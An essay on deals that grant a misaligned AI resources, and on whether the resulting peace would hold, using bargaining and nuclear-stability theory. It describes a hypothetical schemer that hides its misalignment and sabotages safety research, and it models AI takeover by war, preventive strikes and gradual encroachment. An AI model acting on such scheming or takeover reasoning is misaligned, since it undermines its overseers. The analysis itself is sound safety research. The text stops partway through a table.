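# Sharing the long-run future with a misaligned AI that holds its own resources: would the peace last?

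## The offer of a share, and what it would mean for the peace to be stable

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it and who live with it. Researchers in AI safety worry that such a system, once capable enough, would attempt a takeover, meaning an attempt to gain control of what humans hold, by force or by other means. Most of their work aims to prevent misalignment or to catch it early. A smaller line of work addresses the case where those efforts fail and someone builds a misaligned AI anyway. The proposal is for humans to offer the AI a secure share of the future in return for cooperating instead of trying to take everything. That share, called the grant, could be anything from a sum of money to a distant galaxy.

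In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says the only prerequisite is that the AI acts as though it can make deals. The proposal doesn't require a theory of machine consciousness.

### What a deal would look like

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* works through a hypothetical example set in 2028, in which an AI company uses a model called CoCo-Q for nearly all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q is a schemer, an AI that hides its misalignment and behaves well for strategic reasons. It would like to dominate the future but knows it is too weak to try, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research where nobody is likely to notice. Nine months later the company deploys a stronger model that is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

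In the version with a deal, the company approaches CoCo-Q first and donates to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In exchange, CoCo-Q shows how it is dangerous, stops the sabotage and reports the security holes it knows about. It may spend the donation on anything harmless, but most of the money stays in escrow until civilisation is stable and investigators with better tools can check whether the AI kept its word.

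CoCo-Q has good reason to accept. Redwood Research is considering AIs with at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future, and a newer model will soon replace CoCo-Q. Humans may not have to give up much. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* raises the possibility that some AIs would be completely satisfied with a trillion dollars, or perhaps a trillion trillion. If economic output grew in proportion to energy use, an economy using all the Sun's energy would earn the larger sum in a few hours.

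Stronger AIs cost more. The research group Forethought works through a hard case in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*: an AI that values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and that gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half of the universe's resources to stay peaceful. That is how galaxies come into the discussion. Roughly in order of how much freedom they leave the AI, the grants under discussion are:

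- Computing time in a secure environment, including an "easy retirement" in which the AI runs at slow speed.
- Money that humans spend for the AI, on a cause it cares about.
- An invested fund that the AI directs, with trustees to vet the spending. Redwood Research mentions computing power for working out what it values, copies of the AI in a data centre, and even replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves and an industrial base from local material.
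- Land, or a state. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests both, partly because two sides that each have territory could more easily agree on limits to a war.
- Star systems, galaxies, or some large fraction of control over the future.

*On owning galaxies* dismisses the last item, treating the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of vastly superhuman AI as a failure of imagination. The objection has some force even for people who reject its conclusion, because a deed to a galaxy has value only to the extent that its holder can defend the galaxy or others are willing to leave it alone.

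The trouble with the whole idea is that a grant made to secure an AI's cooperation may later help it attack. An AI values a grant because it can use it for its own ends, and the resources that serve almost any end (energy, computing power, factories, more copies of itself) are also useful for fighting. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* therefore rules out immediate payments that give an AI free control of resources it could use for a takeover. The massive payments come later, after humans have solved alignment and grown rich. Redwood Research's escrow works in a similar way.

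Postponing the AI's share protects humans during the dangerous early years, but eventually the AI receives it. The AI then holds resources in its own right, alongside a human side made up of humans and the AI systems that act for them. Redwood Research sees grounds for optimism in the deal because it gives the AI equity in a future that humans control. This is a good argument while the share is in escrow, since the AI would forfeit it by cheating. Once the AI has its star system, it would forfeit only what the human side is able to take back.

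### Stability in nuclear strategy

Nuclear strategists use the term "strategic stability" for a standoff that neither side has reason to upset. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) includes a history of the idea and several rival definitions. In the foreword, Thomas Schelling, an economist central to developing the idea, recalls that the word "stability" came from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a disturbance.

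The idea grew out of a study of American bomber bases that Albert Wohlstetter led in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In a crisis, the bombers would fly to overseas bases within Soviet range and park close together, beside their fuel. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85% of the B-47 bombers there. The United States had many times more bombs than the Soviet Union, but this did little to help, because bombers that cannot survive an attack have to take off first or risk being destroyed on the ground. Wohlstetter later compared two sides in this position to gunfighters in a Western duel.

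By Schelling's test, a balance is stable when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Equal arsenals are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Each side needs a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, and needs to know that the other has one too.

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. Crisis stability exists when neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability exists when neither has a reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that the other would gain from striking first in a future crisis. Acton treats these as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears an attack on its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within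 months, as Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, or build new ones over years. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed the same concerns in their 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, which commits both to removing incentives for a first strike and favouring weapons that would survive one.

Acton's definition of strategic stability covers attacks motivated by fear and deliberately leaves out those motivated by greed. That is too narrow for a deal with a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours from the start and which might attack simply because it expects to win. In the wider sense, which is more useful here, strategic stability means that neither side, now or later, expects to gain by attacking or by arming for an attack.

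Nuclear deterrence theory only partly applies to an AI that can copy itself. In Schelling's theory, weapons kept deterrence stable if they could hurt the other side's people but could not destroy its nuclear forces. In practice, as Acton recounts, both superpowers also planned to strike first if they expected an attack. Even the theory fits AIs badly because, as Goldstein points out, they may have no civilians or cities. Destroying one copy of an AI that has a thousand others would hardly punish it, so a threat would have to target something else it values, probably the resources it needs for its goals. Copying also helps keep the peace, because if no surprise attack can eliminate every copy, an attacker has less to gain from trying one, and the AI has less reason to strike first for fear of losing everything.

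Self-improvement is worse for the peace, mainly because it threatens arms-race stability. An AI that makes itself more capable has in effect built up its forces, even if it has built no weapons. Goldstein expects AI power to grow with data and computing, to jump when new abilities emerge unexpectedly, and possibly to accelerate as AIs improve AIs. Humans watching this growth have to guess where it will stop.

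The peace would also have to last a very long time. If the chance of war were one in a million per century, which would be remarkably low by historical standards, the chance of getting through a billion years, or ten million centuries, without a war would be about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that the risk never falls. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that it might fall a long way, because there may eventually be no important technology left to discover, and because AIs do not age and can pass on their values exactly. Unchanging values would remove a danger that Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) treats as basic to relations between states, namely that a state content with its borders today may have new leaders or new ambitions tomorrow. But they would also keep a hostile AI hostile, preserving the original conflict as well as the original promise.

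### Three ways to lose the peace

The most obvious way the peace could fail is that the AI accepts the grant while it is weak, uses it to grow stronger, and attacks once it expects to gain more than it would lose.

Humans could also attack first out of fear. If the AI is growing faster, people may conclude that it is better to fight now than later on worse terms. Political scientists call this preventive war, and Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The AI can follow the same reasoning and may attack before the humans do. So a war could start even if the AI was satisfied with its share and meant to keep the deal.

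Or nobody attacks, and the AI expands in small steps. It occupies an unclaimed asteroid, then puts a warning station beyond the border, then adds something to protect the station. Jervis describes how empires grew this way when they sought buffers in areas with no other great powers, because each acquisition needed another to guard it. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the "gateways of India" that Britain had to defend were further from India. No single step is worth a war, but together they might amount to a takeover, even if the AI didn't plan one from the start.

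The remedies interfere with each other. If humans arm heavily, an AI attack becomes less promising, but the AI has more reason to fear a preventive strike. This is the security dilemma of Jervis's title, in which many of the things a state does to become safer make others less safe. Tolerating small trespasses reduces tension but invites more of them. Answering every trespass with force would stop the gradual encroachment but could turn a stray probe into a crisis.

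### Offence, defence and distance

The severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance. Jervis says the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He splits this into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, which matters mostly for arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in place, which matters in crises. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

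A rough calculation shows why the ratio matters so much for a grant. Suppose the AI holds a share *a* of all resources and the human side holds the rest. Let *R* be the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, divided by the defender's resources. If each side can commit everything it has, the human side can hold out as long as *R* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a grant of one tenth, that means *R* above 1/9, so humans would be safe even if defence took several times as many resources as attack. To hold its tenth against everyone else by its own strength, the AI needs *R* above 9.

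A small grant is therefore fairly safe for the human side. It is quite unsafe for the AI unless conditions are strongly defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. Otherwise, the AI would have to rely on human promises or on some means of retaliation. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including that an attacker can concentrate on one star while a defender has to guard them all, and that the shares may change.

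Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can also be wrong. Jervis points to 1914, when Europe's governments expected the attacker to win quickly and felt strong pressure to move first, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Humans and AIs would have even less experience to judge from.

Distance adds light lag, the delay that the speed of light imposes on seeing, signalling or striking. Light takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, a little over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. A question and its answer take twice as long. An observer sees a distant rival as it was when the light left it, and any response arrives later still.

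Writers often describe the size of the parties using the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they can use. A Type I civilisation commands roughly the energy available to a planet, Type II that of a star (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun) and Type III that of a galaxy (around 10³⁷ watts). Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. An AI with a single star would therefore have enough energy to send spacecraft almost anywhere, including across an agreed border.

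All of this simplifies the conflict to one between two parties. The AI could be a single agent, a swarm of identical copies or a union of different systems, and Goldstein holds that the structure of the game matters more than which of these the AI is. That seems right for working out who would win a war, but it is less convincing for promises. No company or government can make promises on behalf of all of humanity, and the AI systems on the human side might have goals of their own. A second misaligned AI with its own grant could become an ally of the first. Distance divides the parties further, since a settlement at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer from home and would have to decide on its own whether to shoot.

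## When keeping the share is worth more than attacking

War destroys things that both sides want. If two sides could agree on how a war would probably turn out, they could divide everything roughly in line with that outcome and also share what the fighting would have destroyed. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they sometimes fight instead. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) built the bargaining model around this puzzle, and Goldstein applies the model to AI and humanity.

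In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range.

### The shares that both sides prefer to war

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war and *d* the fraction of all resources that the war would destroy. Suppose the winner takes whatever survives and the loser gets nothing. The AI then expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, so it prefers peace if its share is larger than that. Humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) and prefer peace if they keep more than that, so the most they would let the AI have is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

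Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. If they fought, the AI would end up with 30% × 80% = 24% of the original resources on average, and humans with 70% × 80% = 56%. Humans would therefore give up at most 44% to avoid war. Any share for the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both sides than fighting.

The width of this range is always exactly *d*. If the war would destroy half of everything, the range runs from 15% to 65%. If the AI could take over by hacking and persuasion, destroying only 1%, it runs from 29.7% to 30.7%, and a small error by either side would put the grant outside it. Cheap wars are hard to bargain away. (What a war between galaxies would physically cost is a question for a later section.)

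The same arithmetic gives the AI some protection. Even if humans were certain to win, they would lose more by fighting than they could recover by taking back a grant smaller than *d*. But seizing one small AI settlement might destroy far less than a general war would, and a smaller *d* gives the AI less protection.

Fearon makes three assumptions to show that there is a range of deals both sides prefer to war: there is some true chance of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over. The third is a reasonable assumption for money, energy or star systems. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, since the parties can compensate each other with something else, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the range exists even for indivisible prizes, and puts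 more weight on large, rapid shifts in power as a cause of war, because they can make both sides doubt that today's bargain will last.

Goldstein also limits the model to cases where AI power is broadly comparable to human power. As one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, its losses from fighting approach zero, so it has little reason to negotiate.

### How the AI values more resources

Suppose an AI values every unit of resources equally and has a 10% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. For keeping its share to be worth at least as much as attacking, that share must be at least 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%.

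An AI with diminishing returns, for which each extra unit is worth less than the one before, needs a much smaller share. If it values a share *x* at √*x*, war is worth 0.1 × √0.8 ≈ 0.089 to it, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.089² ≈ 0.8%. If a millionth of the universe would satisfy an AI completely, and it values each part of that millionth equally, it needs only a tenth of a millionth.

| The AI's values | 10% chance of winning | 50% chance | 90% chance |
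|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8% | 40% | 72% |
| Square root | 0.8% | 20% | 65% |
| Satisfied by a millionth | 0.00001% | 0.00005% | 0.00009% |

*Smallest share that keeps the AI from attacking, if war would destroy 20% of everything*

While it is weak, the square-root AI needs a much smaller share than the linear AI to prefer peace, but at a 90% chance of winning it needs nearly as much. Gently diminishing returns make a small chance of taking everything unattractive, but they do little to reduce the appeal of a near-certain win. An AI satisfied by a fixed amount needs only a small share, whatever its chance of winning.

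Increasing returns have the opposite effect. An AI that values a share *x* at *x*³, because it cares mostly about having nearly everything, and has a 10% chance of winning would attack unless it got at least 37% of the universe. Humans who value resources linearly would give up at most 28%, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon rules out such gamblers among heads of state, with Hitler as a possible exception, because they would soon lose their states, but no similar process has removed them from among AIs.

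Mixed values may be more realistic than any of these. Suppose a tiny grant would give an AI half of everything it could ever want, and the other half grows in proportion to its share of the universe. With only the tiny grant, it would stay peaceful until its chance of winning passed about 56%. Adding a further tenth of the universe would raise that threshold only to 61%. In a case like this, nearly all of a grant's effect on peace comes from its first, tiny part.

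The human side could also use the model to check, at any later date, whether the AI's share is still large enough. A linear AI that holds a share *s* stays peaceful only while its chance of winning, *p*, is below *s*/(1 − *d*). With a tenth of all resources and *d* at 20%, that limit is 12.5%. The square-root AI with the same tenth would stay peaceful up to about 35%. A linear AI that was sure to win would need 80% of all resources to have no reason to attack. So if *p* rises, a grant that was generous on the day of the agreement can become too small without either side breaking a promise.

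The test is also too optimistic for humans, because it assumes that an AI loses everything if its attack fails. The AI might keep half its holdings, perhaps because they are too far away or too well defended to seize. In that case, the linear AI with a tenth of everything would attack at any chance of winning above 6.7%. If it would keep all its holdings, any chance of winning would be enough, ignoring losses from the attack itself. Strong defences that make an AI feel safe in its territory also reduce what it would lose in a failed attack, although the same technology on the human side should lower its chance of winning.

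### What distrust does to the price

An AI has to discount an offer by the chance that humans won't honour it. Suppose humans sincerely offer half of all future resources. There is perhaps a 50% chance that they would hand them over, since governments fall and people change their minds. The AI also can't easily check what humans tell it, because its developers control almost everything it sees, so it halves the figure again. It would then value the offer at an eighth of all future resources. That would outweigh a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but probably not one with a 20% chance.

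Doubt about whether humans will pay can leave no offer that both sides would accept, even if neither is greedy. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. If it fully trusted the offer, it would accept 8%. If it thought there was only a 25% chance of being paid, it would need an offer of 32%, but humans who meant to keep their word would offer at most 28%. At that level of trust, an AI with more than a 31% chance of winning would reject even a promise of the entire universe. With a 10% chance of winning, the square-root AI would still settle, but for 12.8% instead of 0.8%.

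For an easily satisfied AI, the size of the offer hardly matters. Its decision depends almost entirely on whether it thinks it is more likely to receive the promised share than to win by attacking. Even after receiving the share, it still has to consider whether humans will let it keep what it has. An AI satisfied with a millionth of the universe might still attack if it saw a 60% chance of being left alone and a 70% chance of winning.

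Humans have more room to bargain if the AIs want different things. If 20 of them plan a revolt that has a 50% chance of success and would leave them 80% of the universe to split equally, each expects 2%. Satisfying all of them would take 40%, the same as for a single linear AI, but humans may need only one to expose the plot. Even if that AI sees only a 25% chance that humans will keep their promise, an offer of a little over 8% should be enough to get its help.

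### Training AIs to prefer small, safe payments

Because so much depends on the AI's values, Forethought proposes training AIs in advance to be averse to risk in resources. If an AI then turned out to be misaligned, humans could still afford to pay it to cooperate. Forethought recommends that an AI with wealth *w* in dollars value it at 1 − e^(−*αw*), which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. With *α* at 0.01, $100 gives the AI 63% of the most satisfaction it could ever have, and $500 gives it over 99%, so even owning the universe would add less than 1%.

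Forethought then gives this AI a choice between a rebellion with a 50% chance of success and a payment it has a 51% chance of receiving. The AI would choose the payment if it were at least about $394, or around 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. If the AI put the chance of payment at 90%, $81 would be enough, but at 49% no sum would work. At 51%, an AI with an *α* ten thousand times smaller would want about $3.94 million, which is still trivial compared with a galaxy.

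If this worked, nobody would need to give the AI star systems, which would remove most of the danger of a grant. Forethought compares the payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to generals, which make a coup less tempting and do little to help one. An AI with these values would also avoid risky investments, so it would be hard for it to grow rich enough to take over gradually.

Risk aversion deters only risky acts, which is a particular problem for a long peace. Forethought warns that too much of it could make an AI prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Even at the recommended level, an AI that is confident nobody will respond has no reason to leave an unclaimed asteroid alone. So training an AI to be risk-averse might prevent a war for everything without stopping the AI from expanding in small, safe steps.

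A very cautious AI might also attack out of fear, because it cares enormously about avoiding disasters and taking over might look like the surest way to avoid them. Forethought argues that such an AI values softening a disaster almost as much as preventing one, and that it can soften one by spending its payment. In Forethought's example, rebelling would halve the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10%, but the AI still cooperates because it expects to have its payment to spend in slightly more than half of the disasters. This seems right when the payment survives the disaster, but the argument doesn't help if the disaster the AI fears is that humans will confiscate its holdings.

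Current models show some risk aversion without special training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much of a gamble's average value a model gives up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at the highest stakes. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. These results are encouraging, but the effect is far too small. A 15% discount would only lower the share the linear AI needs to prefer peace from 8% of the universe to 6.8%.

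Training can push much further. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an AI with Forethought's recommended values, gave them to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as that copy would. They then offered choices between bets. For example, an AI with $70,000 in the bank could take the cautious bet, an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. It would lose its whole balance if the bet it chose failed.

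Both Gemma models adopted the character almost completely, but the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. When the test's format changed, the best-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for alternative versions trained on the standard test. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused bets that were only slightly worth taking. All four models also favoured immediate rewards more strongly than before, which is a drawback for deals whose rewards come years later.

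None of this tests how an AI would act if it had a real opportunity to take over. Forethought reports that caution learned at low stakes carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. It also acknowledges that an already ambitious, scheming AI could give cautious answers throughout its training and keep its ambitions.

### Whether the caution would survive

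Forethought argues that a sophisticated AI would have no particular reason to decide that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is silly. These preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit the AI by offering it a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.

Forethought's values also keep an AI cautious when it can take many gambles, which some other kinds of risk aversion do not. The square-root AI would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100. But if it were offered that choice a thousand times, it would rather flip every time, because luck would average out and it would end up with about $50,000 instead of $40,000. An AI with Forethought's values treats each flip as worth about $38 and a thousand independent flips as worth about $38,000, so it takes the sure money either way. This difference could matter in space,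 where an AI spread over many star systems might attack many neighbours separately instead of staking everything on one war. If those attacks were independent and individually small, the square-root AI could come to prefer attacking.

Forethought's argument is fairly convincing about an AI thinking over its own values, but it applies less to the systems that AI builds. A cautious AI should want cautious successors, since an ambitious successor might gamble away everything the AI has. But it would have to get a more capable system to share its goals, which its own makers failed to do, and it might fail too.

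Copying creates a different problem. Forethought considers an AI whose copies care only about their own pay, and recommends paying every copy to be safe. Humans can afford this if they control how many copies run, but an AI with its own territory could decide that for itself. A trillion copies that each wanted $394 would want $394 trillion in total, and that total could keep growing for as long as the copies kept multiplying. Although each copy would be easy to satisfy, the population would behave much more like the linear AI.

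### Disagreement about the odds

The argument so far assumes that both sides have the same estimate of *p*. If the AI is more optimistic about its chances than humans are, it may demand more than they would ever give. The range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting disappears when the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20% of everything. For example, if the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning and humans think it has a 20% chance, the AI wants at least 40%, but humans would give up at most 36%.

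Goldstein expects humans and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war. Multiple-choice test scores don't show how an AI would do in a war, and there are no earlier wars between AIs and humans to learn from. The two sides may also reason differently from the same evidence. Fearon would attribute that to limits on reasoning, because fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, but the disagreement still leaves no deal that both sides prefer to war. Goldstein worries most about people who can't imagine an AI as anything but a tool, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. Such people wouldn't offer an AI anything on account of its strength.

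Fearon argues that two sides don't simply tell each other how strong they are because each gains by exaggerating its strength to get better terms, and sometimes by hiding it to keep a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe announcements about the improvement.

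An AI that had found a flaw in human defences would be in much the same position. Humans would discount a vague claim to have found one, and if the AI showed them the flaw, they would fix it. The AI's real chance of winning might then depend on a flaw it could not use in a negotiation.

War can also break out when both sides agree on *p*, because each may misjudge what the other would accept. Suppose everyone puts the AI's chance of winning at 10%, but humans don't know what it values. They think there is a 90% chance that a millionth of the universe would satisfy it and a 10% chance that it values resources linearly. Offering 8% would avoid war in both cases. Offering a millionth would satisfy the first kind of AI, but a linear AI would go to war, and humans would then lose 28% of everything on average. The expected loss from the smaller offer is therefore about 2.8%, compared with 8% for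 the safe one, so humans who cared only about their expected share would make the smaller offer and accept a 10% risk of war. Asking the AI what it values wouldn't settle the matter, since an easily satisfied AI would do better by claiming to be linear.

### AIs that want humans to lose

Fearon's argument that war is wasteful has an exception for parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake. An AI that valued human losses in themselves would be close to such a party. Both sides normally gain from a compromise because it avoids the destruction of war, but this AI would see some of that destruction as a benefit.

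Suppose the AI values an outcome at its own share minus *k* times the humans' share. The least it would accept then rises from *p*(1 − *d*) to *p*(1 − *d*) + *dk*/(1 + *k*). With a 10% chance of winning (*p*), 20% destruction (*d*) and *k* equal to 1, that minimum rises from 8% to 18%. Humans would still give up as much as 28%, so the range of shares both sides would accept is half as wide as before, and it shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

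The range of shares that both sides would accept vanishes sooner if humans also mind what the AI holds, and they might have good reason to. For example, an AI could use its galaxy to create and torture digital minds, and many people would then count every star it held as a loss, however far away. If humans minded the AI's holdings as much as they valued their own, the largest share they would give up would fall to 18%, which is also the smallest the AI would accept. If either side cared any more than that, they could not agree on a share.

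A larger grant can keep a greedy AI from attacking, but not an AI that wants humans to have less. Humans would have to rely on that AI being unable to win. They would also have to recognise it before granting it resources, when it would have every reason to pretend to be merely greedy.

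## How a grant can shift power later

Two sides can both prefer a division to war and still fight if one of them expects to grow stronger. Once it is stronger, it can demand more despite its earlier promises, so the other side cannot trust it to keep the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even when neither side bluffs or miscalculates, and both agree on who would win a war today and who would win one later.

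### An example with two periods

Suppose the resources at stake yield one unit in each of two periods. Humans have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second, because the AI is growing. War permanently destroys 20% of the resources, and whoever wins in the first period holds the rest for both periods. Attacking in the first period is therefore worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 units to humans.

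If humans wait, they can get at most the whole unit in the first period, which the AI would willingly let them have. In the second period, the AI need only offer them what they could expect from fighting, which by then is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, less than they expect from attacking immediately, so they attack.

More generally, if humans have a chance *p*₁ of winning now and *p*₂ later, and war destroys a fraction *d*, they attack when 2*p*₁(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 + *p*₂(1 − *d*). With *p*₁ at 0.9 and *d* at 0.2, humans keep the peace only if *p*₂ is at least 0.55.

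This war leaves both sides worse off than an 80/20 split in both periods would. Humans get 1.44 on average and the AI gets 0.16, while the split would give them 1.6 and 0.4. But in the second period, fighting would be worth 0.72 to the AI, so it would have no reason to settle for the promised 0.2.

Humans are the attacker here, and not just because of the particular numbers chosen. When a declining side is already weak, a small transfer is enough to keep it from attacking. An AI with a 10% chance of winning today, facing replacement by a better model, expects only 0.16 from war, and humans could give it that much at once. In this example, only a side with more than a 62.5% chance of winning today can expect more from war than a whole period's resources, which is more than the other side could give it immediately. Humans are in that position during the early years of a grant.

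The example assumes that the AI dictates terms in the second period. If humans dictated them instead, they would tolerate a fall in their chance of winning to 30%. A fall to 10% would still lead to war, because they would keep only 0.28 in the second period. If war were more destructive and ruined half of everything, attacking would be worth 0.9 to humans, less than a single peaceful period, so no future decline in their chance of winning would justify it.

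This affects how alarming a sudden jump in AI ability should be. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a country that builds superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could punish it for breaking earlier treaties. Rivals might therefore attack before that happens, even if they would happily live beside a superintelligence that they knew would leave them alone. Fearon is less worried. His paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that such AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If that is right, war between nuclear states would still be ruinous and a preventive attack would still be unattractive. The same risk should make humans slower to attack an AI that can retaliate. But nuclear weapons would deter an AI less if it had copies in many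 places.

### How large a shift, and how fast

In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the periods go on forever. If the declining side cares almost as much about distant periods as about the present one, it attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, that threshold is 25 percentage points. The declining side attacks even if it would get the best possible terms after the shift, because one last good period before the shift counts for little against an endless future.

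Powell finds the same threshold for surprise attacks. A side that negotiates passes the chance to strike first to the other side, which amounts to a shift in power. If striking first rather than being struck first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, then under any division at least one side would rather attack.

A slower shift gives the declining side more good years, but whether it is slow enough to make peace worthwhile depends on how far ahead that side plans. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a fall from 90% to 10%, humans keep everything until the AI's rise is complete and 28% from then on. War now would give them 72% on average throughout. If they count all years equally, peace can be better than war only if the rise takes up at least about 61% of the time they care about. A rise lasting about 61 years is slow enough for people planning a century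 ahead, but one lasting ten thousand years is much too fast for people planning a million years ahead. Caring about the long-run future therefore also gives people a reason to fight early.

Humans could also have a reason to attack even if power never shifts. Powell points out that a state may prefer war to maintaining forever the forces that deter one. Humans who hold 90% of all resources and have a 90% chance of winning expect 72% from war. If guarding the border permanently took more than 18% of all resources, fighting once to remove the threat would look better.

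### Concession by small steps

In the cases so far, the AI has grown on its own. A grant can also shift power directly if the thing granted is useful in a war. The standard example is the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967, which gives whichever country holds it a military advantage over the other.

Concessions can weaken the side that makes them and invite further demands without leading to war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows this in a model where, in each round, one state seizes some territory and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. The odds of winning a war depend on the territory each state held in the previous round. War never happens if neither state enjoys gambling, territory can be divided as finely as they like, and the odds change smoothly as territory changes hands. Under these conditions,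 the state making the demands can always take a slice too small to be worth a war, and it does so repeatedly.

If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the slice is *c*(1 − *δ*)². Here *c* is the damage war would do to the side giving way, measured in rounds' worth of the whole territory, and *δ* is how much that side values the next round compared with this one. Suppose the AI makes the demands, a round is a year, and war would do humans damage equal to two years' worth of the whole territory. If they value next year at 90% of this one, the AI can take 2% of all territory every year and go from a tenth to a half in 20 years. If they value next year at 99%, it can take only 0.02% a year, and the same expansion takes 2,000 years. More patient humans lose territory far more slowly, but the AI still takes over without a war.

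The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects each side's chance of winning a war. If a small gain in territory near equality greatly improves that chance, the larger side eventually takes all or nearly all of the territory. If territory matters less, Fearon finds that almost any starting division drifts towards equality. Suppose an AI with a tenth of the territory has a 30% chance of winning. It can threaten war to get more, and humans would rather concede than fight. Each concession raises the AI's share by more than its chance of winning, so its share keeps growing until both reach about half.

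This seems to contradict the idea that strong defences make a small grant safe, because every war in the model ends with one side eliminated, so an AI that is good at surviving is also good at conquering. Fearon notes that a separate advantage for whichever side is defending widens the range of stable divisions. So for a small grant to stay small, the AI's forces should be good at holding territory but bad at taking it.

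Concessions that shift power suddenly can make war possible again. If giving up one ridge would take a state from probably surviving a war to probably losing it, the state may fight for the ridge, even though it would have given up the same area elsewhere. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in power can cause war between very patient states. Powell traces this to the assumption that war does damage only once, which becomes negligible compared with an endless future. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction *d* of what there is to divide, only a large jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause war.

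For a grant, the equivalent of the Golan Heights might be the first factory that can copy itself, or the first launch site beyond the reach of human weapons. Humans could sensibly refuse to hand over either one while granting other resources worth a thousand times as much. Dividing the concession into smaller pieces doesn't help, because a launch site is only useful whole.

### Growth after the grant

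Most of the danger may come from what the AI does with its grant. Suppose it starts with 1% of all resources and grows them by 30% a year, while humans start with 99% and grow theirs by 10%. The AI's share reaches 5% after ten years, 22% after twenty, half after a little over 27, and 89% after forty. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share, humans' chance will have fallen by about 25 points by year 21, so by Powell's threshold they would have reason to attack long before the AI caught up.

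| AI's starting share | AI grows 12% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
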